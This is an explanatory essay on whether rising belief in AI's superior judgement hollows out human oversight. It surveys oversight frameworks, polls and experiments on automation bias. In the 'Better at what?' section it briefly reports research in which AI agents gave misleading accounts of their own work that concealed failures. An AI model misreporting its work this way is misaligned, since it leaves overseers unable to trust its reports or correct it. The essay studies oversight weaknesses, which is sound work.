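# Could fading belief in human cognitive superiority undermine meaningful human oversight of AI?

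## What is human oversight for, and what makes it meaningful?

Human oversight of AI means the ways people monitor, question, correct, overrule or stop an automated system. Hospitals, welfare offices, lenders and software teams rely on it, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require it. People usually imagine oversight as a person reviewing what the system proposes and rejecting it when it is wrong. This works only if the person can tell when the system is wrong and is willing to act on that. Both are harder to assume once the person believes the machine has better judgment.

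*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes two imaginary hospitals where an AI tool called DocBot writes the treatment plans. One hospital carries out the plans automatically, and in the other, doctors review each plan and can change it. In the article's example, DocBot gets 90% of diagnoses right and doctors get 80%. A reviewing doctor who knew these figures would know that overruling DocBot whenever she disagreed would bring the ward's accuracy down to her own 80%, while approving everything would keep it at 90%. To do better than both, she would have to pick out the particular cases in which DocBot is wrong, and she can't identify those from the two averages.

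In interviews about an AI for checking feeding tubes on chest X-rays, reported in *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), some clinicians worried that junior colleagues would lack the confidence to overrule what the AI had flagged, even though they would formally have the final say.

### What oversight is supposed to deliver

Human oversight is meant, most obviously, to reduce errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, reports that a later audit found 93% of those accusations wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The comparison is rough, since the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, but it suggests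 that a reviewer can prevent many errors and still leave many uncorrected.

MIDAS was a bad system, but catching errors is a stranger job when the system is good, because organisations often automate a task to improve on the people who did it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that human monitors must then check a machine the organisation installed because it outperforms them, a task she called impossible.

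Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a regulator might want a person involved, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy. One is to make someone answerable for the outcome. They accept this as legitimate where the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the person may serve as what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone": the nearest operator absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a collision, and shields the designers and managers behind the system. A signature from that person identifies whom to blame but doesn't show that anyone was in control. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice.

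Oversight should also keep decisions contestable. A patient or benefit claimant may want to know why a decision went against them and to have someone reopen it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) focuses on whether the person judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. People need this even when a system is highly accurate, because one that is right 99 times in 100 is still wrong about one patient in 100. But contestability requires a reviewer who can explain or change the decision. In-Mind warns that patients may assume the doctor can do both when she can do neither, and trust DocBot more as a result.

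Finally, oversight can include the power to stop a system altogether. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, asks in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) whether operators have "stop-the-line" authority. It describes this as a right to halt the entire system on suspicion of a systemic problem, without fear of reprisal. Operators do not need better judgement than the system on any single case to use this authority. A doctor who could never diagnose better than DocBot can still notice that it has prescribed the same drug to forty patients in a row.

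Perceived superiority, a person's belief that the AI's judgement on a task is better than their own, therefore affects some of these purposes more than others. It directly weakens a reviewer's reason for trying to catch errors, but gives much less reason to abandon an appeal or a stop button.

### In the loop, on the loop, and reviewing the aggregate

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system run by itself and steps in when needed. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare these positions to a gate and a switch, respectively. On the DocBot ward, the plan either waits for the doctor's signature or goes ahead in ten minutes unless the doctor vetoes it. A distracted doctor would delay treatment in the first arrangement and let it go ahead in the second.

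Aggregate review works on a longer timescale. A reviewer reads logs, samples past decisions and tracks error rates over days or months, then changes how the system behaves in future. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this systemic oversight and gives the example of a designer who watches for drift (a model's gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) and eventually retrains the model. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate.

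Each position has a typical way of failing. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the strongest control but is slow, and turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises; people who watch the system become less vigilant over time; and aggregate review scales well but detects harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining them according to the stakes. Combining them also helps when the machine is better than its human overseer, because an aggregate reviewer can compare DocBot's plans with what later happened to the patients and find a fault without having to trust her own diagnosis over DocBot's.

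Baum and Laux conclude from their distinction that a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without real judgement, is a component of the process and does not oversee it. They reserve "human oversight" for the switch position, held by someone with the preparation and capacity to use it. Ordinary usage is looser and counts the approving doctor as an overseer too. Under either definition, a compulsory signature does not show that the signer exercised judgement.

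### Four conditions for effective oversight

Human oversight is meaningful when the person's own judgement can change the outcome, and does change it when the system is wrong. If the person approves whatever the system proposes, the oversight is only nominal. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly distinguishes involvement that improves decisions from involvement that is a formality.

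What has to be true of the person for oversight to fall on the right side of that line? The fullest answer comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. Taking the reduction of risk as the main aim, they set four conditions, all of them necessary:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A dead stop button, or an objection that nobody reads, is only a "pseudo-option".
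- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes keeping attention on work that may be very dull.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the other interests at stake.

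On this account, someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. Oversight is effective when that person also has fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

Sterz and colleagues chart which factors help or hinder each condition. They list automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, as a threat to epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, but not to causal power. Their chart does not automatically apply to perceived superiority, which is a belief rather than a way of behaving, but it is a good guide to where that belief could weaken oversight.

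Fading belief in human cognitive superiority most threatens epistemic access. A doctor who expects DocBot to be right has less reason to open the scan, and if she doesn't open it, she doesn't know what it shows. Sterz and colleagues observe that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system performs reliably. Self-control can then weaken too. After months of skipping checks without bad consequences, people may develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey named "learned carelessness", and find it hard to look closely even when they mean to.

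The condition of fitting intentions is harder to apply. Overseers can have the wrong motives for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability. In experiments with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, which the EDPS describes, participants were no more inclined to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. But the doctor who trusts DocBot may approve its plans because she wants to protect her patients and thinks overruling it would endanger them. It would be odd to say she has the wrong intentions, yet she no longer checks the plans. She lacks knowledge of the case in front of her and relies instead on a belief about DocBot's average performance.

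A change in belief does not by itself remove an overseer's causal power, since the override button still works, but institutions can remove it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment advisers had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Faith in the algorithm does not seem to have been their motive, but it would give managers one more reason to discourage or forbid overrides.

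### Relying too much and relying too little

Several terms for how people respond to machine advice are easy to confuse. Deference can be wise or foolish, whereas automation bias is always a mistake.

| Term | Meaning | On the DocBot ward |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Adopting the machine's answer in place of one's own judgement, wisely or not | The doctor suspects pneumonia, reads "pulmonary embolism" and goes with DocBot |
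| Automation bias | Accepting an automated suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong | She approves penicillin although the chart on her screen records an allergy |
| Commission error | Acting on a wrong machine suggestion | She orders surgery that DocBot wrongly recommends |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it | She overlooks a bleed on a scan because DocBot raised no alert |
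| Automation neglect | Giving machine advice less weight than its accuracy warrants | She keeps to her own reading of rashes, where DocBot has a far better record |
| Calibrated reliance | Relying on a system as much as its reliability on the case at hand justifies | She signs quickly for common infections and re-examines the rare diseases on which DocBot often fails |

Researchers have found that people can rely on AI too much or too little. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians working alone correctly diagnosed 63% of a set of cases on which an AI was inaccurate, and 53% when they also saw the AI's output. The drop measures the harm of bad advice, not the net effect of having the tool. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave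 AI predictions too little weight.

People's beliefs seem to affect how much they rely on AI advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper on how people update their views after an AI recommendation, also found automation neglect. Its estimates suggest that participants gave the AI more weight the more accurate they believed it to be, and less weight the more confident they were in their own first assessment. So a higher opinion of the AI could improve the decisions of someone who starts out neglecting good advice, at least up to a point.

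### From belief to empty control

The fear that growing respect for AI will hollow out oversight is a claim about cause and effect, in four steps:

1. The AI comes to seem better than the person at the task.
2. The person checks its output less.
3. Errors that the person would have caught now pass.
4. The control becomes nominal.

Any of these steps might fail to lead to the next. A doctor may think DocBot is better than she is and still read every scan, out of professional habit or because her name is on the plan. She may check less but miss no more errors than before, if she could never have spotted DocBot's errors anyway. And even if errors get past her, oversight as a whole may still be meaningful if an auditor finds them the following week and has the system changed.

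Oversight can also become nominal without any such belief, since an overloaded reviewer may approve everything despite having a low opinion of the system. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against welfare claims and issued debt notices wherever the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because management set volume targets. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, identifies overload and fluent output as the conditions under which review becomes a formality.

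To judge whether oversight is meaningful, we need cases where the system was wrong and the reviewer had the means to notice, preferably with some measure of what the reviewer believed about the system beforehand. A 98% approval rate cannot show that oversight exists in name only, because reviewers should approve 98% of the outputs of a system that is right 98% of the time. It also cannot show why they approved.

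### Better at what?

"The AI is better than me" can express three beliefs, and they justify different amounts of deference.

The narrowest claim is that the AI is better at one task. Comparing its answers with outcomes can show whether this is true, and if it is, some deference on that task makes sense. But the person may still have information that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine a tool that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A physician who knows about the refusal should adjust the estimate, even if the tool is better at the calculation.

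A broader belief is that the AI is better in general. People who believe this extend their trust from tasks where the system's performance has been measured to tasks where it hasn't. They also have little reason to ask whether the system handles a particular kind of case well, which they need to do to calibrate their reliance on it.

The remaining belief is that the AI can be trusted to work towards what its overseers want. Skill is poor evidence for this. If a hospital tuned DocBot to shorten stays, DocBot might predict recovery times better than any doctor but still recommend discharges that suit the hospital more than the patient. The difference between skill and trustworthy aims matters more with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts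 of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. A reviewer who relies on an agent's report of its work because the agent is the better programmer is treating skill as evidence of honesty.

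## Are people coming to see AI judgement as better than their own?

Many people rate AI's abilities highly, but the main surveys measure different things. Some researchers have asked whether AI is smarter than the respondent, others whether it would make better decisions than a politician, and others whether people are willing to trust it. The same person could say yes to one of these questions and no to another.

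### Smarter than the person using it

The most direct evidence comes from an Elon University survey of 500 American adults who use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 26% thought the models they used were "a lot smarter" than themselves, and 23% thought them "a little smarter". Another 18% thought the models about as smart as themselves, 20% thought them less smart, and 14% didn't know. The survey ran from 21 to 23 January 2025 and had a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points.

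So about half of users believed that a model was smarter than they were. Since 52% of American adults used LLMs at the time, that is roughly a quarter of all adults. The views of non-users are unknown, and some may have avoided chatbots because they had a low opinion of them. Among users, women were more likely than men to choose "a lot smarter" (30% compared with 20%). Users with college degrees were more likely than others to say the models were a lot less smart than themselves.

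It isn't clear what people meant by "smarter". Only 39% of the same users said that their main model showed a capacity to think and reason much or some of the time. So at least one user in ten thought a model was smarter but did not credit it with regular reasoning. Perhaps they meant that it knows more facts. Only 10% of users relied on these systems a lot for things that were important to them, while 28% relied on them somewhat and the rest little or not at all.

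"Smarter than me" expresses a broad belief that isn't tied to a particular task. A nurse might say ChatGPT is smarter than her and still trust her own judgement about which patients are about to get worse.

### Better than a politician

The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions about AI with about 1,000 people in each round. It has repeatedly asked participants whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In the fourth round, in May 2025, 38% agreed, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. The Project's own *How the World Lives with AI* gives 37% for the 2025 rounds together.

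The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports much higher agreement, at 58%. This looks like a mix-up, because 58% is also the share of fourth-round participants who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests.

Only 28% of those participants trusted elected officials to do the same. People who prefer an AI to politicians they distrust may still think little of the AI and highly of their own judgement. The ninth round supports this reading. In it, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would like their communities to make decisions. 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, and 8.4% wanted another human to. About half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves.

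When participants in the same round were asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% still said that it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One common explanation was that humans should make the decision because they are the ones it affects. That reason would hold however accurate AI became, so it gives people grounds to want human oversight even if they no longer believe that humans judge better.

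The questions were hypothetical, and the people answering them were an unusual group. The Collective Intelligence Project recruits online, two-thirds of the ninth-round participants were under 35, and the project does not present the results as a nationally representative poll. In its 2025 rounds, the project also found that a sizeable minority, 28% of participants, would let an AI overrule existing laws or officials if it worked out that the result would be better.

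### Able, but not trusted

The largest survey measures trust in AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Their report, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that 66% of people used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

People distinguish between AI's competence and its trustworthiness. About 65% believed AI systems are technically able to give accurate and reliable output, while 52% believed they are safe, secure and ethically sound. The gap appeared across countries. In Finland, where people were especially wary, half thought AI provides a helpful service, but only a third thought it safe and secure to use.

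The researchers also defined trust broadly, to include willingness to share information with an AI system as well as to rely on its output. A patient who thinks an AI is excellent at diagnosis might not trust it in this sense because she doesn't want to share her medical history. So the 46% figure probably understates how many people respect AI's judgement. The 65% figure doesn't measure perceived superiority either, since someone can think a system is accurate but believe she is more accurate.

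Although trust was low, two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Finding out whether a higher opinion of AI makes people check even less requires experiments rather than opinion polls.

Human oversight is one of the things that makes people trust AI. Four in five respondents said they would be more willing to trust a system with assurances such as human oversight or reliability monitoring. BCG (2026), a consultancy, found that nearly two-thirds of citizens wanted human oversight built into digital public services. On the DocBot ward, this could mean that patients trust DocBot because a doctor checks its plans, while her own trust in DocBot leads her to check them less.

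### Who treats AI as an authority?

Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, studied what sort of person defers to AI. "Algority" is their word for the tendency to grant authority to an algorithm where one might otherwise defer to a human expert. They gave 610 people in Italy a questionnaire that measured trust in automation, belief that automated systems perform almost perfectly, and respect for traditional authority, followed by a set of scenarios. In one, the respondent is falsely accused of a crime and chooses who will try the case: judges, a jury, an AI that calculates the probability of guilt, or some combination. In another, a friend's directions to her own house conflict with the satnav.

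People with more trust in automation were somewhat more likely to expect AI to make fewer errors than renowned experts, and to accept its judgement in several of the scenarios. People with more respect for traditional authority were slightly less willing to let an AI try them in court. These links were all weak. The strongest correlation was 0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation, which leaves more than nine-tenths of the variation unexplained. Milella and Cabitza call the practical implications minimal.

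One question went straight to oversight. Suppose that an AI is consistently more accurate than the average human expert at a high-risk task. Respondents could say that:

- humans should always have the last word and be free to disagree;
- humans should have the last word but disagree only with solid evidence that the machine is wrong;
- the AI should replace humans;
- such a situation can never arise.

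The second answer keeps a human in charge but shifts the burden of proof onto that person. Respondents with high faith in automated performance did not differ detectably from the rest on this question. But they agreed slightly more than the rest with a general statement that algorithms should replace humans wherever possible, as did respondents with high trust in automation. In this sample, the link between positive views of automation and support for replacing people was less clear when the question offered ways to keep a human in charge.

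These respondents don't represent the public of 2026, though. Milella and Cabitza started with computer science students in Milan and let the questionnaire spread through their contacts, so over 60% of respondents were under 26. They collected the answers between November 2022 and January 2024, when chatbots were far weaker.

### A trend, or a set of snapshots?

The best evidence of change over time suggests that faith in AI is not growing. The University of Melbourne and KPMG had surveyed 17 of the 47 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so they could compare the earlier and later answers.

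| Across 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| People willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| People who see AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| People who feel worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| People who think the benefits outweigh the risks | 50% | 41% |

Use of AI rose while trust in it fell. The researchers suggest that experience taught people about AI's limitations as well as its capabilities. Alternatively, "AI" may have made many respondents think of film recommendations in 2022 and essay-writing chatbots two years later.

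The Global Dialogues point weakly in the other direction. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that, over three rounds between March and August 2025, more people each time agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. The change was small, covered only five months, and came from different participants in each round. The post on the ninth round reports 36.6% agreement but gives no date, so that figure can't be added to the series.

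The available figures don't establish a trend in how many people see AI judgement as better than their own. The Elon figure covers only January 2025, so it can't show whether the belief is spreading. All the figures on AI's competence with known dates also predate the striking results of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

There is even less evidence on whether experts differ from the public. The closest comparison is of how they expect AI to affect people. SSRS, a polling firm, questioned 1,005 American adults for Elon University in July 2025 about 12 human capacities, including the capacity to think deeply and confidence in one's own abilities. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems on the essence of being human* reports that the public expected AI to do more harm than good to all 12 over the next decade, whereas experts expected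 this for nine. But someone can expect AI to reduce people's confidence in themselves whether or not they think its judgement is better than people's. The radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight suggest that professionals may be slow to accept that AI is better than they are in their own field, though one profession is not enough to establish this.

### Where the belief is right, and where it goes too far

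On some tasks, people who think AI judges better than they do are now correct. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases, where both had to ask questions and order tests to work towards a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

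These gaps are much wider than the hypothetical gap between DocBot and its doctors, so doctors who routinely overruled the system would harm patients far more. A generalist would be right to think the system is better at this task. But the comparison doesn't measure how specialists would perform in their own fields, and simulated cases leave out what a physician learns from examining a patient in person.

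Another example comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Few mathematicians could claim a better record. Yet OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Schoolchildren learn to look for sign errors, such as a plus where there should be a minus.

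In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google systematically studied AI failures on easy questions. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, basing them on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86% under a stricter standard, which required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

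Kelly and colleagues' results show that a model can be excellent on average and still get something wrong that almost anyone would get right. They don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the study started from known failures. An overseer can catch such an error without being the better diagnostician or mathematician, but only if she checks the answer. Believing that the system is smarter than she is does little to help her decide which answers to check. Trying the system herself may not help much either, because if she asked each question once, almost all the answers would be right and she could easily miss the questions it answers correctly only some of the time.

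## Does believing the machine is better make people stop checking it?

It can, but many experiments show only that people often accept wrong answers from an AI. To find out whether belief is the reason, researchers have to change what people think of the AI while keeping its answers the same. If they can't do that, they can measure people's opinion of the AI and see whether that opinion predicts how closely people check its answers.

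He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) point out in *Knowing About Knowing* that two older findings seem to contradict each other. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistakes, which they called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that advice from an algorithm influenced people more than advice from a person, which they called algorithm appreciation.

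Both can be true, because someone may start with a high opinion of an algorithm and lose it at the first blunder they see. If so, overseers who seldom learn how their decisions turned out will rarely see the blunders, and aversion will do little to protect them from trusting the algorithm too much.

### How often people accept wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

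In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

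| Share of puzzles solved correctly | Working alone | Chatbot gives right answer | Chatbot gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. These figures include people who never opened the chat, so the effect on those who did was larger. Access also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% among those who worked alone. Their confidence did not reliably fall when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

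Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They add that it is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. The chatbot in their study was wrong about half the time, but it still helped slightly overall. If we average the first experiment's figures for right and wrong chatbot answers, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it.

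Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi tried to rule out sensible delegation by using an AI that was usually wrong. They asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to the AI cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%. So people can follow an AI even when doing so makes them much less accurate. They may still have been sensible to ask it, because they had no particular reason to expect a model that can discuss films fluently to get such details wrong.

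Professionals also follow wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%.

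Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. The trial can't rule that out, because both groups saw advice from ChatGPT and neither saw the same errors in a textbook or a colleague's note. The trial is good evidence that physicians with AI training can still be misled by bad advice, but it doesn't show that they trusted the advice because it came from an AI.

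In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians more opportunity to discover that the AI was wrong. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug. They read that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. In fact the drug worked equally well for both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it, and the physicians saw each patient's outcome right after making their decision.

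The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average was 51 for "low" patients and 69.5 for "high" patients. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero for both groups. The physicians rated it 47 for "low" patients and 68 for "high" patients.

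Some of this deference may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and their profession teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept this but argue that 60 recorded outcomes should at least have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug. They had earlier found the same pattern among internet users who weren't explicitly told that the labels came from an AI. That fits the reply from Zwaan and colleagues that a wrong label can mislead people whether or not a machine produced it.

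### Do people who think more of the AI check it less?

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more checked it less. Those who scored higher on a short scale of trust in AI consulted the chatbot more. In the first experiment, among people who had consulted it, those who scored one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

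This is a correlation, and the researchers measured trust after the puzzles. Someone who has just relied on a chatbot for six answers may report more trust in it partly for that reason. Trust is also broader than a belief that the machine is better. But low ability probably doesn't explain the result, because trust had little relation to scores on the intelligence test.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from simulated drone strikes. In the first experiment, 135 people saw a series of eight aerial images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, chose again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could make mistakes,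 but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their answers 58% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, close to chance. In a second experiment, 423 online participants changed their answers 67% of the time, the Houston Herald reports. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, but they too gave their ratings after the task.

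However, the people who switched to the robot's answer were not convinced by it. In the first experiment, their confidence averaged 49 out of 100 before the robot spoke and 48 after they switched. Those who kept their own answer had started at 66. Self-doubt therefore seems to have mattered as well as respect for the robot. Someone who is unsure what she saw may accept the robot's answer for much the same reason she would accept a stranger's.

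Other studies don't show the link between opinion and deference. In the first of the physician experiments, Vinas and colleagues found that neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability predicted how closely their treatment decisions followed its labels, though the researchers had expected both to matter. Either could still have had an effect too small to detect with 105 physicians, but deference was common among people who didn't think especially highly of AI.

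People can also think an AI is capable and still refuse to defer to it on some questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human on ethical decisions. None of the participants who heard the robot's advice mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a machine could understand right and wrong. One considered the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. People don't always notice what has influenced them, so these comments are weaker evidence than the drone choices, but they fit the survey finding that most people would keep AI out of criminal sentencing no matter how accurate it became.

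### What happens when researchers change the belief

The cleanest test is a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024). Participants read game-show transcripts and judged who was lying, with advice from an AI that was either good or poor at the task. Only some of them learned how good their AI was. People who relied on the poor AI without knowing its quality were less accurate than they would have been alone, while those who learned its quality returned to their usual accuracy. The good AI helped people whether or not they knew it was good.

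The poor AI was equally bad in both cases, so the difference must come from what people knew about it. High expectations of AI were part of the reason they had relied on it too much. But the experiment lowered people's opinion of a bad system, whereas overseers of advanced AI will often have a high opinion of a good one. It also doesn't show that anyone read the transcripts more carefully, since people may only have given the AI's advice less weight.

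Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, did measure how hard people worked. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each for a post that required mathematical ability. He took the applicants' details from an international survey of adult skills that had tested their mathematics, so he knew which of them were good at it. Some recruiters had no AI. The rest had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and he told them how accurate it was. They could test this in eight practice rounds with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

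Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time and effort on the applications than those with the 75% AI, and were more likely to follow its recommendation. They also made less accurate decisions, despite having better advice. Experienced recruiters accounted for this result. They improved on the weaker AI's recommendations, but with the AI that was always right they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, because they sometimes overruled it.

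Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a simple model. The AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* describes how precise the AI is. At *a* = 1 the score is worthless, and the higher *a* is, the more the score reveals. If a share *p* of all candidates are good, then the probability that this one is good is:

p·sᵃ⁻¹ / [p·sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p)·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹]

The recruiter can go by this probability or study the application. Studying it always reveals the truth but takes effort *C*. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so she studies the application only if the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, where the AI leaves her unsure enough to make the effort worthwhile.

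A more precise AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose half of the candidates are good, studying an application lowers the recruiter's payoff by 0.1, and the AI gives a candidate a score of 0.8. With the less precise AI (*a* = 2), the recruiter is 80% sure that the candidate is good, so she studies the application and makes the right decision. With the more precise AI (*a* = 3), she is 94% sure, so she doesn't study the application, and 6% of such decisions turn out wrong.

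The recruiter in this model behaves rationally, because avoiding a 6% chance of error is not worth an effort of 0.1 to her. Her employer, who is affected by the bad hires, might want her to make the effort anyway. The model also assumes that a person who makes the effort always gets the answer right. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort improved accuracy without guaranteeing a right answer, decisions could still get worse as the AI improved, but a good enough AI would more than make up for the lost effort. On the DocBot ward, where a careful doctor is right 80% of the time and DocBot 90%, the loss from the doctor's inattention would be much smaller than in the model.

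Recruiters who expected a better AI also had one, so the experiment varied both belief and accuracy. But the AI's accuracy could affect how hard they worked only through what Dell'Acqua told them or what they noticed themselves, so belief probably caused the drop in effort. This experiment is therefore the best evidence here that a higher opinion of an AI reduces checking.

### The same grade from a colleague or an AI

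Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of an AI label. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had graded it and others that an AI system had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. Some teachers saw a grade that was too harsh, because the student had four right answers and deserved 8, while the rest saw one that was too generous, because the student had only one right answer and deserved 2.

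The AI label had a detectable effect when the grade was too harsh, but not when it was too generous. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade chose a new one that was on average 1.4 points away from the fair grade, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap between the two groups was 0.3 points, or 22% of the colleague group's average error.

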